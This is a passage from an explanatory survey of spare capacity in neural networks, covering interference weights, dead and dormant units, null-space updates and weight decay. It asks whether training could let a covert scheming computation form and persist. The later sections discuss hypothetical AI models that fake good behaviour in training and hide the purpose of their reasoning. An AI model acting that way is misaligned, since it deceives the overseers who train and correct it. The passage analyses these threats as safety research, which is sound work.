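If x₁ is 3, then h is 3, y₁ is 3 and y₂ is 0. If x₂ is 3 instead, h is −3, y₁ is 0 and y₂ is 3, so the outputs match the inputs in both cases.

To study such a network, researchers often list the direct effect of every feature on every output. Each entry in the list is a virtual weight, found by multiplying the real weights along the path. Here there are four:

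| | Effect on y₁ | Effect on y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | −1 |
| x₂ | −1 | 1 |

The two entries of −1, half the table, never affect the result, because they only produce negative values, which the last step turns into zero. Removing them from the table would do no harm, but the network has no separate parameter for either one. The effect of x₂ on y₁ is the weight from x₂ to h, which is −1, times the weight from h to y₁, which is 1. To make it zero, one of those weights has to be zero, and then the network loses either x₂ or y₁. The unit also has no room for a third feature, because any signal that feature sent through h would activate y₁ or y₂.

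Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such entries interference weights. They exist because features share units, and they either don't affect the loss or make it worse. If n features share d units and the network reads each feature at full strength, the squares of the interference weights must add up to at least

n²/d − n

For the single unit above, this gives 2, the sum of the squares of the two −1s. One of the toy models that Olah and colleagues studied had 100 features in 20 dimensions. Its minimum is 400, spread over 9,900 entries, which gives each entry a typical size of 0.2. Adding one more feature would raise the minimum to about 409. So superposition doesn't impose a sharp limit on the number of features, but each new one adds interference with those already there. How much this raises the loss depends largely on how often the features occur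 together.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, have since found interference weights in a trained language model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights, which connected tokens, positions, 4,096 learned features and the scores for possible next tokens. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to any next token was to "utions". But "utions" never followed "IN" in the training text, so this connection made the prediction worse whenever it had an effect.

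The researchers estimated how much removing each virtual weight would change the model's predictions, then removed the weights with the smallest effects first. Removing 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

The removable 70% of virtual weights can't be separate storage locations, because there are about 232 million of them, 80 times the model's 2.9 million parameters. The 70% figure therefore doesn't measure the model's spare room. Turner and colleagues make the same point about editing, writing that ablating (removing) a virtual weight "has no counterpart as an edit to the original parameters". Changing one number in the vector for "IN" generally changes that token's direct connections to all 4,096 possible next tokens.

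The useful connections also outnumber the parameters. Of 7,765 randomly sampled virtual weights, 47.6% raised the average loss when removed individually. Many of these effects were tiny, but keeping 90% of the total benefit would take an estimated 2.4% of the virtual weights. That is about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters. Keeping only about 1%, roughly the number of parameters, badly hurt performance.

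This was a very small model, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. A different choice of features might give a shorter list, but the model would have the same number of parameters.

Interference weights could still matter for safety in another way, because they are real connections and one could have an unexpected effect on an unusual input. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think it likely, though far from certain, that alignment researchers can ignore them. Turning many interference weights into an organized computation would mean changing parameters that the useful connections also depend on.

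### Merging duplicates

Further training could in principle merge duplicates and release the space they occupy. The simplest case is two identical neurons that respond to an input x in the same way, σ(wx), and have the same outgoing weight c. Their combined output is

cσ(wx) + cσ(wx) = 2cσ(wx)

One neuron with an outgoing weight of 2c could produce the same output, leaving the other free to respond to something else. The network could reach this state without any rise in loss by shifting outgoing weight from one neuron to the other. But gradient descent doesn't do this, because identical neurons have identical gradients, so every update keeps them identical.

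Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) found in *Stochastic Collapse* that training often creates neurons that duplicate one another. The noise from random batches can pull neurons in the same layer together, sometimes even where separate neurons would give a lower loss. Two image classifiers had large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights, and larger training steps usually left fewer independent neurons. This merging makes a network simpler but doesn't give a new computation anywhere to start. However, real neurons are only nearly identical, and in a simplified model, reducing the step size let some of the lost structure grow back. Regrowth took longer when the network had come closer to losing that structure completely.

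Merging whole circuits is harder. Howe and Wingate tried to encourage it by showing models the same passage in two copies of the language, one after the other. The models quickly learned to translate between the copies almost perfectly, but for most numbers of copies their loss on ordinary text did not improve. In the 15-million-parameter model, it improved only with eight copies. A billion-parameter model also improved with eight copies, but only when at least half the training data consisted of such pairs, and it got slightly worse with two copies.

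Without paired text, weight decay made almost no difference. With three-quarters of the text in pairs, strong weight decay lowered the final loss of a model with six copies to about 4.07, close to the 3.93 of a model with one copy. With five copies, the loss stayed near 4.34 at every strength of weight decay. It is unknown why the benefit appears only above a certain number of copies.

A more direct method rewarded the model for giving the same passage similar activations in different copies. This removed about 84% of the extra loss with six or eight copies, 26% with four and none with two. A stronger version, which compared each passage with more alternatives, removed about 43% with two copies.

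An uneven mix of languages can also encourage sharing. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) had earlier used the same kind of cloned vocabulary in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*. When two copies of English each made up half the text, the model did worse than two separate models trained for half as long, and the disadvantage grew with more training. When one copy made up 90% of the text, the model learned the rarer copy as well as if it had seen about twice as much of it. A model trained on ten equal copies also shared some of what it learned between them, but its perplexity was 35.5, compared with 21.9 for a model that saw all the text in one copy. In experiments with English and French, Schäfer and colleagues found no evidence that an uneven mix brought the model's internal representations of the two languages closer together.

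Representations of real languages do sometimes converge during ordinary training. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, examined saved copies of BLOOM, a family of multilingual language models. They activated neurons that responded to earthquakes in Spanish text while the model wrote freely. Early in training, this made the model write about earthquakes in Spanish, but late in training it mostly produced English. By then, about a sixth of the 500 neurons most specific to a concept in one language were also among the top 500 for the same concept in another. Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that limited capacity drives this convergence, but they did not measure whether the convergence freed any capacity.

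Limited capacity can also prevent a network from reaching a better solution. In one experiment, Johnston and colleagues used fewer relationships, so that memorizing two-step answers lowered the loss faster than learning the underlying facts. Small models filled up with memorized answers and never learned to combine facts, although the better solution would have fit in them. This is probably because they would first have had to lose some memorized answers to learn the facts, which would have raised the loss.

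Even when duplicates merge, the freed capacity may not stay unused. In Howe and Wingate's successful runs, the loss on ordinary text fell most of the way to the single-copy level, which suggests that the freed capacity went into predicting text. A covert computation would have had to occupy that capacity before training used it for text prediction.

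## When gradient descent can fill unused capacity

Finding room in a trained network is only useful to a new computation if training can put something there. A change to the weights draws on usable slack if it meets three conditions:

1. It leaves existing behavior intact, so the loss on the data the network already handles does not rise.
2. It can alter the function, so the output differs on at least one input.
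3. A gradient reaches it. When training adds a task that would benefit from the change, the loss on that task slopes in the right direction.

The two-weight networks from earlier show that a change can meet one condition without meeting the other. Moving along the flat direction in the shared-job network fails the second condition, and changing *b* in the learned-zero network fails the first. Changing *b* meets both conditions in the silent-input network, a·x₁ + b·x₂, where x₂ is always zero in training.

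Whether a gradient reaches *b* depends on the new task. The gradient of the squared error with respect to *b* is

2 × (output − target) × x₂

If x₂ stays at zero, so does the gradient with respect to *b*. Suppose instead that the new task includes an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 5 and a target of 10. Starting from *b* = 0, the gradient is −100, and one step of size 0.01 moves *b* to 1, halfway to the required value of 2.

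### A unit that is free but out of reach

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. Consider a unit with one input x:

h = max(0, wx + c)

A hidden ReLU unit computes h = max(0, wx + c) and adds vh to the network's output. Let w = 1, c = −3 and v = 2, and suppose x is always between 0 and 1 in training. Then wx + c is always negative, so h is always zero. Neither deleting the unit nor giving v a random value changes the network's output on the training data, so the unit passes even the overwriting test, which a learned zero fails.

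The unit could also do something new. Raising *c* from −3 to −1 would leave it silent for every x up to 1, but at x = 2 it would add 2 to the output. Gradient descent can't make that change. If e is the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output, the gradients are

- for v: e × h
- for w: e × v × x if the input sum is positive, otherwise 0
- for c: e × v if the input sum is positive, otherwise 0

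At x = 2 the input sum is −1, so all three are zero, however large the error. Researchers call a unit dead if it outputs zero on every input. This unit would become active on a task with x = 4, where its input sum is 1, so whether a unit is dead depends on the data. It could also become active if earlier layers changed its inputs.

We can repair the unit simply by giving it new incoming weights, say w = 1 and c = −1, and setting *v* to zero. This doesn't change the network's output on any old input, but h is now 1 at x = 2, so the gradient for *v* is e and training can use the unit. With other incoming weights, the unit might also fire on old inputs, and changing *v* would then change the network's output on them.

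The number of dead units in a layer is a poor guide to how much capacity a task needs. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, studied agents that learn Atari games through early layers with fixed random weights. In Pong, only 3 to 6 of the 64 units in the first trained layer stayed alive. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, 59 to 63 stayed alive. The game was the same, but the layer's inputs were no longer clustered tightly far from zero. When they are, a unit is likely to be on for every screen or off for every screen.

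Keeping more units alive did not always help. In Breakout, a much lower learning rate kept 36 to 46 units alive instead of 9 to 26, but the agents scored lower, though slower learning may have caused this. These results come from small networks and mostly single runs, but they are enough to show that units can die because of where their inputs lie. A large fraction of dead units therefore doesn't mean that the task was easy and left capacity to spare.

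### Dormant units and the loss of plasticity

In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tracked inactive units in ordinary game-playing agents. They divided each unit's average activation by the average for its layer and called the unit dormant if the ratio was at or below a threshold. The share of dormant units rose throughout training. Units that went dormant mostly stayed that way, and deleting them did not affect the agent's performance.

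Sokar and colleagues tested whether these agents had plenty of room to learn something else, as the usual reasoning from compression implies. They trained an agent with many dormant units to imitate a better agent, but the agent they were training got worse over time, while a freshly initialized network of the same design kept improving. The two networks differed in more than their dormant units, so this comparison doesn't establish that the dormant units caused the problem. In a more direct test, the researchers periodically gave dormant units new random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, as in the repair above, and the agents performed better.

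Changing targets seem to be a large part of the problem. When the same researchers trained an image classifier on fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell over time, but it jumped each time they reshuffled the labels during training.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of tasks in sequence. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of photograph, such as cats and houses, and the tasks did not get harder. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a network with no hidden layers, or worse. Reinitializing a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step preserved plasticity, the ability to keep learning. A penalty on large weights also preserved it, which suggests that inactive units were not the only cause of the loss.

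A unit's activity is also an imperfect guide to whether it can learn. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, ranked units in a simulated robot's control network by the size of the gradient they received. Resetting units based on their activity missed many that had stopped receiving useful gradients and erased quiet ones that were still learning. For usable slack, though, the relevant gradient is the new task's. A unit with a large gradient from the current task may be about to become useful for that task, so it is hardly spare.

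Language models can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new data. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation and periodically measured how quickly a copy of each model learned Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned it more slowly, although the effect was relatively small and appeared later in larger models. In a 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer were dormant. But the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, and its share of dormant units stopped rising early in training.

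These models use a smooth activation function, so a dormant unit may still receive some gradient. An engineer could probably prune most of that layer in the 53-million-parameter model with little loss in performance. But the same model had become worse at learning something new, so its prunable units were evidently not serving as spare capacity for learning.

### Which features a network keeps

When gradients do reach the available capacity, features compete for it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes this competition with a model simple enough to solve. A network is trained on a mixture of tasks, each depending on several features of the input. It condenses the input into N numbers, where N is its width, then computes each task's answer from those numbers. The tasks do not share features, and the network has room for N features.

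Each feature has a utility, which is how often the network needs it multiplied by how much it reduces the loss when it does:

u = π × λ

Suppose that task A makes up 90% of the data and has two features, which reduce its loss by 1 and 0.2. Task B makes up the other 10% and has one feature, which reduces its loss by 3. Weighted by each task's share of the data, the features have utilities of 0.9 and 0.18 for task A and 0.3 for task B. A network of width 2 does best by keeping task A's first feature and task B's only feature, which leaves a loss of 0.18.

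Huang and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The loss equals the total utility of all features minus the utility of those the network keeps, so the best network of width N keeps the N most useful features. A wider network keeps the same features and adds the next most useful ones.

This ordering describes the end of training. To explain how a wide network gets there when it rarely sees some tasks, Huang and colleagues look at gradient interference, in which updates for one task undo what the network has learned for another. They show that the common tasks' combined gradient G satisfies

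‖G‖ ≤ 2√(μ₁ × δ)

Here μ₁ is the utility of the most useful common feature, and δ is the total utility the network has not yet captured from the common tasks. As δ shrinks, so does the limit on the push from those tasks. If the common features have utilities 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, a network of width 10 that keeps the ten most useful has a δ of about 0.095 and a limit of 0.62. At width 1,000, δ is about 0.001 and the limit is 0.06.

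The bound is only an upper limit. At the exact optimum for the common tasks, the average gradient from those tasks is zero at any network width. Interference occurs when an example of a rare task moves the network away from that optimum and gradients from the common tasks move it back.

How strongly they pull depends on what the rare feature would displace. Suppose that the network gradually turns one of its N directions from a common feature with utility μ toward a rare feature with utility u. After a turn through an angle θ, the loss has changed by

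ΔL = (μ − u) × sin²θ

Training reverses every such turn if μ is larger than u, because the turn raises the loss. If u is larger, the turn lowers the loss and continues. The easiest common feature to displace is the least useful of the N that the network keeps, which has utility μ_N. A rare feature therefore gets a lasting place once the network is wide enough for μ_N to fall below u.

Suppose the i-th common feature has a utility of 1/i² and a rare feature has a utility of 0.001. The rare feature then ranks between the 31st common feature, with a utility of 1/961 (about 0.00104), and the 32nd, with a utility of 1/1,024 (about 0.00098). A network of width 31 therefore does best with the first 31 common features, and one of width 32 does best with those and the rare one. A rare feature with a hundredth of that utility, 0.00001, would need a width of 317.

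A network that is too narrow repeatedly learns a rare feature and then loses it. Huang and colleagues calculate how fast this loss happens in the simplest case, with one neuron and two tasks. After a rare example, the neuron's alignment with the rare task shrinks by a factor of about e^(−2ηG) over the next G updates on common examples, where η is the step size. With η at 0.001 and 1,000 such updates, about 14% of the alignment remains when the next rare example arrives.

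On a mixture of 32 artificial tasks, the model's prediction closely matched the width at which networks learned each task. Training ten times longer did not enable networks to learn the tasks that ranked too low for their width.

### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same behavior in OLMo, a family of open language models. They trained versions with about 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with examples of made-up tasks mixed in. For one task, they assigned a hidden number to each of 100 arbitrary words. Each example had two of these words, followed by a label for whether the first word's number was smaller. In "address analyze pony", the label "pony" means true. The other task used the same kind of hidden numbers for addition that wraps around at 100.

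They varied the frequency of the examples from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or from roughly 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies and did better on word pairs absent from training, so they were not just memorizing.

The effect of model size depended on how often the comparison task appeared in training. At about 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes had similar task losses once their losses on general text were equal, though the larger models needed less data to reach them. At one example per batch, the smaller models fell behind one after another and their task losses leveled off.

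Models also learned the task less well when the same number of examples arrived in widely spaced groups, such as 100 in every hundredth batch instead of one in every batch. One would expect this if training on ordinary text erodes what they have learned of the task between groups.

To see the erosion more directly, the researchers compared gradients in the neurons most involved in the comparison task, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In batches that contained the task, the similarity between the whole batch's gradient and the direction that would best improve the task was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model.

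Ideally, the gradient from ordinary text alone would have no similarity to the task direction. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity averaged 0.00008 ± 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, it was 0.10 ± 0.09 and swung widely from batch to batch. Swings of this size mean that unrelated text kept moving the weights along the direction the task depended on, although a positive similarity isn't harmful in itself.

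The gradient measurements cover one task and a selected set of neurons, and Huang and colleagues did not test models larger than 4 billion parameters. The artificial tasks also had a reward every time they appeared. The experiments establish that a useful feature can fail to become a lasting part of a language model because more useful features crowd it out.

### A feature that never helps

In Huang and colleagues' model, a feature that training never rewards would have a utility of zero. This is an inference, because they do not discuss such features.

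Suppose first that the network lacks a common feature with utility μ and uses one of its directions for the zero-utility feature. Turning that direction by an angle θ toward the common feature lowers the loss by μ × sin²θ, so the network always does better with the common feature than with the useless one. This holds at any width as long as a useful feature remains to be learned. With utilities of 1/i², one always remains because there are infinitely many features.

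The useless feature could still remain for a long time. A slight tilt toward the missing feature grows by a factor of about 1 + 2ημ per step. With a step size η of 0.1 and a μ of 0.001, the tilt takes about 5,000 steps to grow 2.7-fold. If μ is a millionth, it takes 5 million. Selection for the missing feature is weak in these cases, but with more training it would eventually replace the useless one.

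Now suppose there are only 40 useful features and the network has a width of 50. Once it has learned all 40, changing which useless features the remaining ten directions represent doesn't affect the loss. The gradient on those directions is zero, so without weight decay, training won't fill or clear the unused capacity.

Ordinary text is probably more like the endless list than the list of 40, since there is nearly always another obscure name or fact that a network could learn to predict to lower its loss slightly. But the model assumes that training finds the best use of the available width, and real training often doesn't. In Howe and Wingate's experiments with copied languages, the networks kept duplicates and left useful structure unlearned even though a better arrangement would have fitted. A real network might likewise keep something useless in place of something useful because no small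 change leads from one to the other. Superposition also complicates the comparison, since a language model has no fixed number of slots.

### Packing new tasks into a trained network

Several researchers have tested directly for usable slack by training an already trained network on a second, rewarded task. Mallya and Lazebnik developed one such method, PackNet, for image classifiers in the late 2010s. PackNet trains a network on one task, prunes it, briefly retrains the surviving weights and freezes them. It then trains the pruned weights on a second task, prunes again, and repeats the process so that several tasks can share one network.

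PackNet also stores a list of the weights that belong to each task. When the network performs the first task, it switches off the weights added for later ones, so the pruned positions go back to zero. The weights of a covert computation that ran alongside the main task would not be switched off in this way.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, ran the test without freezing any weights. They added a term to the loss that penalizes changes in the model's predictions on its old kind of text:

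L_total = L_new + λ × L_old

A larger λ protects old behavior more strongly. The model can generate the old text itself, so the method doesn't need the original training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a 6-million-parameter model mostly on English and then taught them Spanish. The first had been trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for getting the best result from a given amount of computing, and it improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second had been trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter and could improve at Spanish only by getting somewhat worse at English. When performance on the original text was strongly protected, heavily trained models sometimes failed to reach the target for Spanish even after 100 passes through the data. Among models with equal losses after their first training, the larger ones forgot less.

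This is the best evidence here that language models can have usable slack. The lightly trained model met all three conditions, since its old behavior survived, its function changed, and gradient descent made the change. The slack was limited, and more training on the original data used it up. This suggests that further pretraining would have filled the room in the lightly trained model with more language.

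Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and Marek and colleagues inferred capacity from model size and training length rather than measuring it. They also repeated the protection test on a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. It learned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge. In one of the smaller experiments, a model trained with low-rank fine-tuning, which confines updates to a product of small matrices, learned less and forgot more, so the training method also affects how much a model can learn.

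### Updates that old inputs do not notice

Other methods protect old behavior by choosing the direction of each update. *KUDA* (2026) sets out the algebra that they share. If x is an old input to a layer with weights W, and an update ΔW satisfies x·ΔW = 0, then

x·(W + ΔW) = x·W

and the layer's output on x does not change. The updates with this property for every old input form the null space of those inputs. Suppose that a unit has three inputs and that, in all the old data, the first two are equal and the third is zero. Adding (2, −2, 5) to its weights leaves its output unchanged for (3, 3, 0) and every other old input. For a new input of (1, 0, 0), the output rises by 2.

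In practice, researchers can only estimate the null space from a sample of old inputs. If one old input was really (3, 2.9, 0), the same update changes the output by 0.2. A single error of this size may not matter, but a hundred in the same direction add up to 20.

Developers who edit facts in language models have run into this problem. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) says that an earlier method, AlphaEdit, is guaranteed to preserve old knowledge only if the null space is exact. According to *BetaEdit* (2026), using an approximate null space lets edits leak into old knowledge, and long sequences of edits eventually cause a catastrophic failure. *BetaEdit* adds penalties for this leakage and for disturbing earlier edits, and reports that models edited with its method kept their general abilities through up to 10,000 edits. This is a lot of new content, but each edit is a single fact rather than a new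 skill.

The methods also differ in how they find free directions. *Learning in the Null Space* (Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth, 2026) uses the directions in which a layer's old inputs vary least, and reports little forgetting on three benchmarks. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) uses the null space of the model's weights, so it doesn't need old data. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) also works from the weights, and steers a language model's updates away from the directions in which the weights have the most effect.

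Judging free capacity from the weights alone is risky, because training may have taught a layer to ignore a direction. In the learned-zero network, the weights are (1, 0), so the second input lies in their null space, but any nonzero weight on that input raises the loss. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared updates in different directions over 11 tasks with images and text. Updates in the directions of least effect caused 2.57% forgetting, against 4.44% for the directions of greatest effect and 4.57% for random ones. The directions of least effect were safer but not empty, which fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that nearly flat directions hold rare facts.

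All of these packing methods deliberately protect the network's existing behavior and reward performance on the new task. Ordinary training partly protects existing behavior too, because damaging it raises the loss as long as training continues on the old data, but it doesn't reward a covert computation. Successful packing therefore supports premise 3 of the compressibility argument for some networks, but not premise 4.

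### How many bits a weight can hold

If a model works as well with 4 bits per weight as with 16, three-quarters of its storage might seem to have been empty, but that doesn't mean training could have used it.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information training can put into a model. They trained small transformers on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorization. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 options takes 11 bits to record, so a sequence contains 704 bits. If a trained model's predictions allow the sequence to be recorded in 100 bits, the model has memorized the other 604.

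As the number of training sequences increased, the total amount memorized rose and then leveled off. This maximum grew roughly in proportion to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can memorize about 450 kilobytes. Gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data, so the true limit could be higher.

Morris and colleagues then changed the numerical precision. Models that used 16 bits per number memorized 3.51 bits per parameter on average, and models that used 32 bits memorized 3.83. Doubling the bits per number increased what the models could memorize by about 9%.

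A 16-bit weight therefore has about 12 bits that training hardly uses for storage, even in a model that has memorized all it can. Such a model has memorized 3.5 bits per weight, so rounding it to 4 bits per weight could in principle preserve everything. Ordinary rounding might still lose some of it, and Morris and colleagues did not test this. So a model that still works after 4-bit rounding could have memorized almost nothing or as much as it can.

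The extra precision is still useful during training because gradient descent makes many small changes to each weight. If the allowed values of a weight were 0.1 apart, rounding after each step would erase a change of 0.001 every time. Once training ends, the extra precision is no longer needed to record such small changes.

Stronger compression could reveal more about whether a model was full. A file with 2 bits per weight can't hold 3.6 bits per weight of information, so a model that kept everything it had stored when compressed to that size could not have been full. The test would have to cover all the stored information, including rare facts and memorized passages. Average loss wouldn't be enough because it can fail to show that rare knowledge is gone, as Singh and colleagues found.

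Morris and colleagues measured how much random-string data a model can store, not its capacity for working procedures, so a model with unused storage by their measure might still lack room for a particular computation.

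## Whether an unrewarded computation would arise and last

Premise 4 of the argument from compressibility is that gradient descent would let a covert computation form in a network's spare capacity and stay there. Experiments have shown that some networks have spare capacity that a new task can use, but those experiments rewarded the new task throughout. Something other than reward would have to produce an unrewarded computation, which would then have to survive training that does nothing to maintain it.

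### Where it could come from

If a computation never improves the output, the loss gives no gradient toward it, so it could arise only by chance. In a completely idle part of the network, the gradient is zero on every example, so even the noise from random batches doesn't move the weights. Noise moves weights elsewhere, but rarely into anything organized. If a small computation works only when 100 weights all have the right sign, random signs will produce it about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Many different computations would count as covert, which improves the odds, but nearly all random settings still compute nothing of interest.

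A covert computation is more likely to grow out of something that training does reward. It could begin as a by-product of a useful circuit. Take three inputs that are each 0 or 1, and a network that should output 1 only when all three are 1:

h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = max(0, h + x₃ − 1)

When x₃ is 0, the network still computes whether x₁ and x₂ are both 1, but the result does not affect the output, so training does not reward h's computation on those inputs. The computation uses no spare capacity and lasts because the network needs the same weights when x₃ is 1. But h can only perform the same computation when x₃ is 0 as when it is 1, so this kind of by-product is very different from a plan.

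A covert computation could also reuse general machinery. A language model that imitates people pursuing goals has to work out how goals can be reached, and applying that ability to another goal may take very few extra weights. Carlsmith makes two rough estimates for a model with a trillion parameters. If at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most a million parameters. Making a concept the model already has into a goal might require only a pointer to it. Picking one concept out of 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) takes 50 bits, or 50 parameters at one bit each, which is one twenty-billionth of the model.

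These estimates cover only the goal, not the reasoning needed to pursue it secretly, which may need its own parameters. A computation's small size also doesn't create a gradient that favors it. One participant in the "spare neurons" exchange granted that a model might need only slightly more complexity to use its goal-seeking machinery outside the usual context, but doubted that training would reinforce that extra step.

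Scheming could avoid this problem by earning reward. If a model does the task well because it decided to scheme, gradient descent will strengthen the reasoning behind that decision. Carlsmith describes how training could produce a schemer from a model that already understands it is in training but whose goal doesn't yet produce the highest scores. Many goals would motivate scheming, so one of them may be close to the model's current goal, and shifting the model to that goal may be the easiest way to raise its score. Because training rewards the resulting reasoning, it isn't strictly covert computation, although the output still hides the reasoning's purpose.

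Reward may not preserve all of a schemer's computation. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, points out that once a model consistently fakes good behavior, its goal affects training only by motivating the faking. Noise or regularization (pressure toward simpler or smaller weights) could then change the goal. Carlsmith writes that a model might also store the conclusion "do well in training" directly. Training might then keep that conclusion and remove the goal that led to it, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer.

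Scheming that reuses existing machinery or is rewarded doesn't need much spare capacity, which weakens the link between compressibility and scheming. A network that hardly compresses at all could still scheme using parts that it also needs for its work, so removing every idle weight from a model would not show that it was safe. Even when a network works with a tenth of its weights, the other nine-tenths may contain nothing organized.

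### How fast an idle weight decays

If an unrewarded computation did form in weights of its own, weight decay would wear it down. Under decoupled weight decay, the usual form for language models, the training program shrinks each weight separately from the gradient update. A weight with no gradient then follows

θ_t = (1 − ηλ)^t θ₀ ≈ e^(−ηλt) θ₀

where θ₀ is its starting value and t is the number of steps. With a learning rate η of 0.0003 and a decay strength λ of 0.1, the weight loses 0.003% of its size at each step. About 74% remains after 10,000 steps, half after 23,000, and 5% after 100,000.

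Training runs usually lower the learning rate over time, which slows the decay. If the average rate is half the starting rate, 22% of the weight remains after 100,000 steps. But the computation may fade faster than its weights. In a network of three layers without biases, shrinking every weight to 22% of its original size reduces the output to about 1%, because the three factors multiply.

Decay also acts on useful weights, and a weak gradient may not hold them up. In the one-in-a-thousand network, both weights should be 1. Under plain gradient descent, each settles where the pull of the gradient balances the decay:

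2(1 − a) = 0.1a, so a ≈ 0.95

0.002(1 − b) = 0.1b, so b ≈ 0.02

Decay nearly erases b, even though training rewards it. Real language models still store many rare facts, partly because optimizers such as Adam scale each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients. But this rescaling has no effect on a weight whose gradient is always zero.

Weight decay can also remove a covert computation that adds too little to the loss for the gradient to remove it, as long as the computation has its own weights. If a computation of strength s adds ½cs² to the loss, then at each step the gradient shrinks s by a fraction ηc and decay shrinks it by a fraction ηλ. With the settings above and c equal to one millionth, the gradient removes only 0.003% of s in 100,000 steps, while decay removes 95%.

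### Circuits that give more for their weight

Weight decay can also favor one of two computations that do the same job. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studies grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to answer new examples correctly. The paper explains this delayed improvement by the efficiency of circuits, the internal mechanisms that produce the answers. An efficient circuit gives the right answer a high score with small weights.

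Suppose that a memorizing circuit and a general one both answer every training example correctly, and that together they must give the right answer a score of 10. The memorizing circuit needs weights twice as large for the same score. Decay penalizes the squared size of the weights, so if size grows in proportion to the score, the penalty is proportional to

g² + 4m², with g + m = 10

where g and m are the scores from the general and memorizing circuits. The penalty is lowest when g is 8 and m is 2, so both circuits survive. In a two-layer network, the score grows with the square of the weights, and the penalty becomes g + 4m. Now it is lowest when the general circuit does everything. Varma and colleagues show that either outcome can occur in their simplified model. A covert circuit that contributes nothing to the score has a best size of zero in both cases.

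To test the theory, researchers trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, then continued training some of the successful ones on a small part of the data. The general circuit still gave the right answer on every remaining example. But memorizing a few examples requires only small weights, and when the number of examples was below a certain threshold, the networks went back to memorizing. Their accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. Training can therefore remove a working computation even if that computation does not increase the loss.

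The final accuracy did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicts, though the decay does affect how long the change takes. The standard settings in these experiments shrink an idle weight 33 times as fast as in the example above, so it would halve in about 700 steps. Grokking also happens without weight decay, but more slowly, and Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. They expect the general idea to apply to larger models, but efficiency is harder to define when many circuits each contribute part of an imperfect answer.

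### Filters that fade during training

Image classifiers provide more direct evidence that decay can clear out unused parts. In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2019) counted a filter (a unit that detects a particular pattern in an image) as inactive if it never responded to any training image. In a seven-layer network trained with Adam on ten classes of small photographs, about 70% of the filters became inactive with regularization, and almost none did without it. Deleting the inactive filters did not change the test error.

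The 70% figure comes from L2 regularization, which adds the shrinking term to the gradient before Adam rescales it. This speeds up the decay of weights with small gradients. With decoupled weight decay of the same nominal strength, 40% of the filters became inactive.

Mehta and colleagues think the filters became inactive because they were too selective. A filter that responds to few images rarely gets a gradient from the task, but the regularizer shrinks it at every step. Larger batches should keep more of these filters active, because each batch is more likely to contain an image that a given filter responds to. If a filter responds to one image in a thousand, a batch of 20 contains such an image about 2% of the time, and a batch of 120 about 11% of the time. On a 200-class dataset, raising the batch size from 20 to 120 cut the share of inactive filters from 63% to 26%. A larger batch would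 not keep an unrewarded filter active, because its task gradient is zero on every image.

The share of inactive filters fell on harder tasks, to 47% with 100 classes and to nearly zero on ImageNet, which has 1,000. The harder tasks presumably kept more filters in use, so the result doesn't suggest that decay would have left an unrewarded filter intact. Language modeling is probably closer to ImageNet than to the ten-class problem, so there may be few idle units for decay to clear. Any units that decay does clear are likely to be dead, so a new computation couldn't use them either.

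### What could keep it in place

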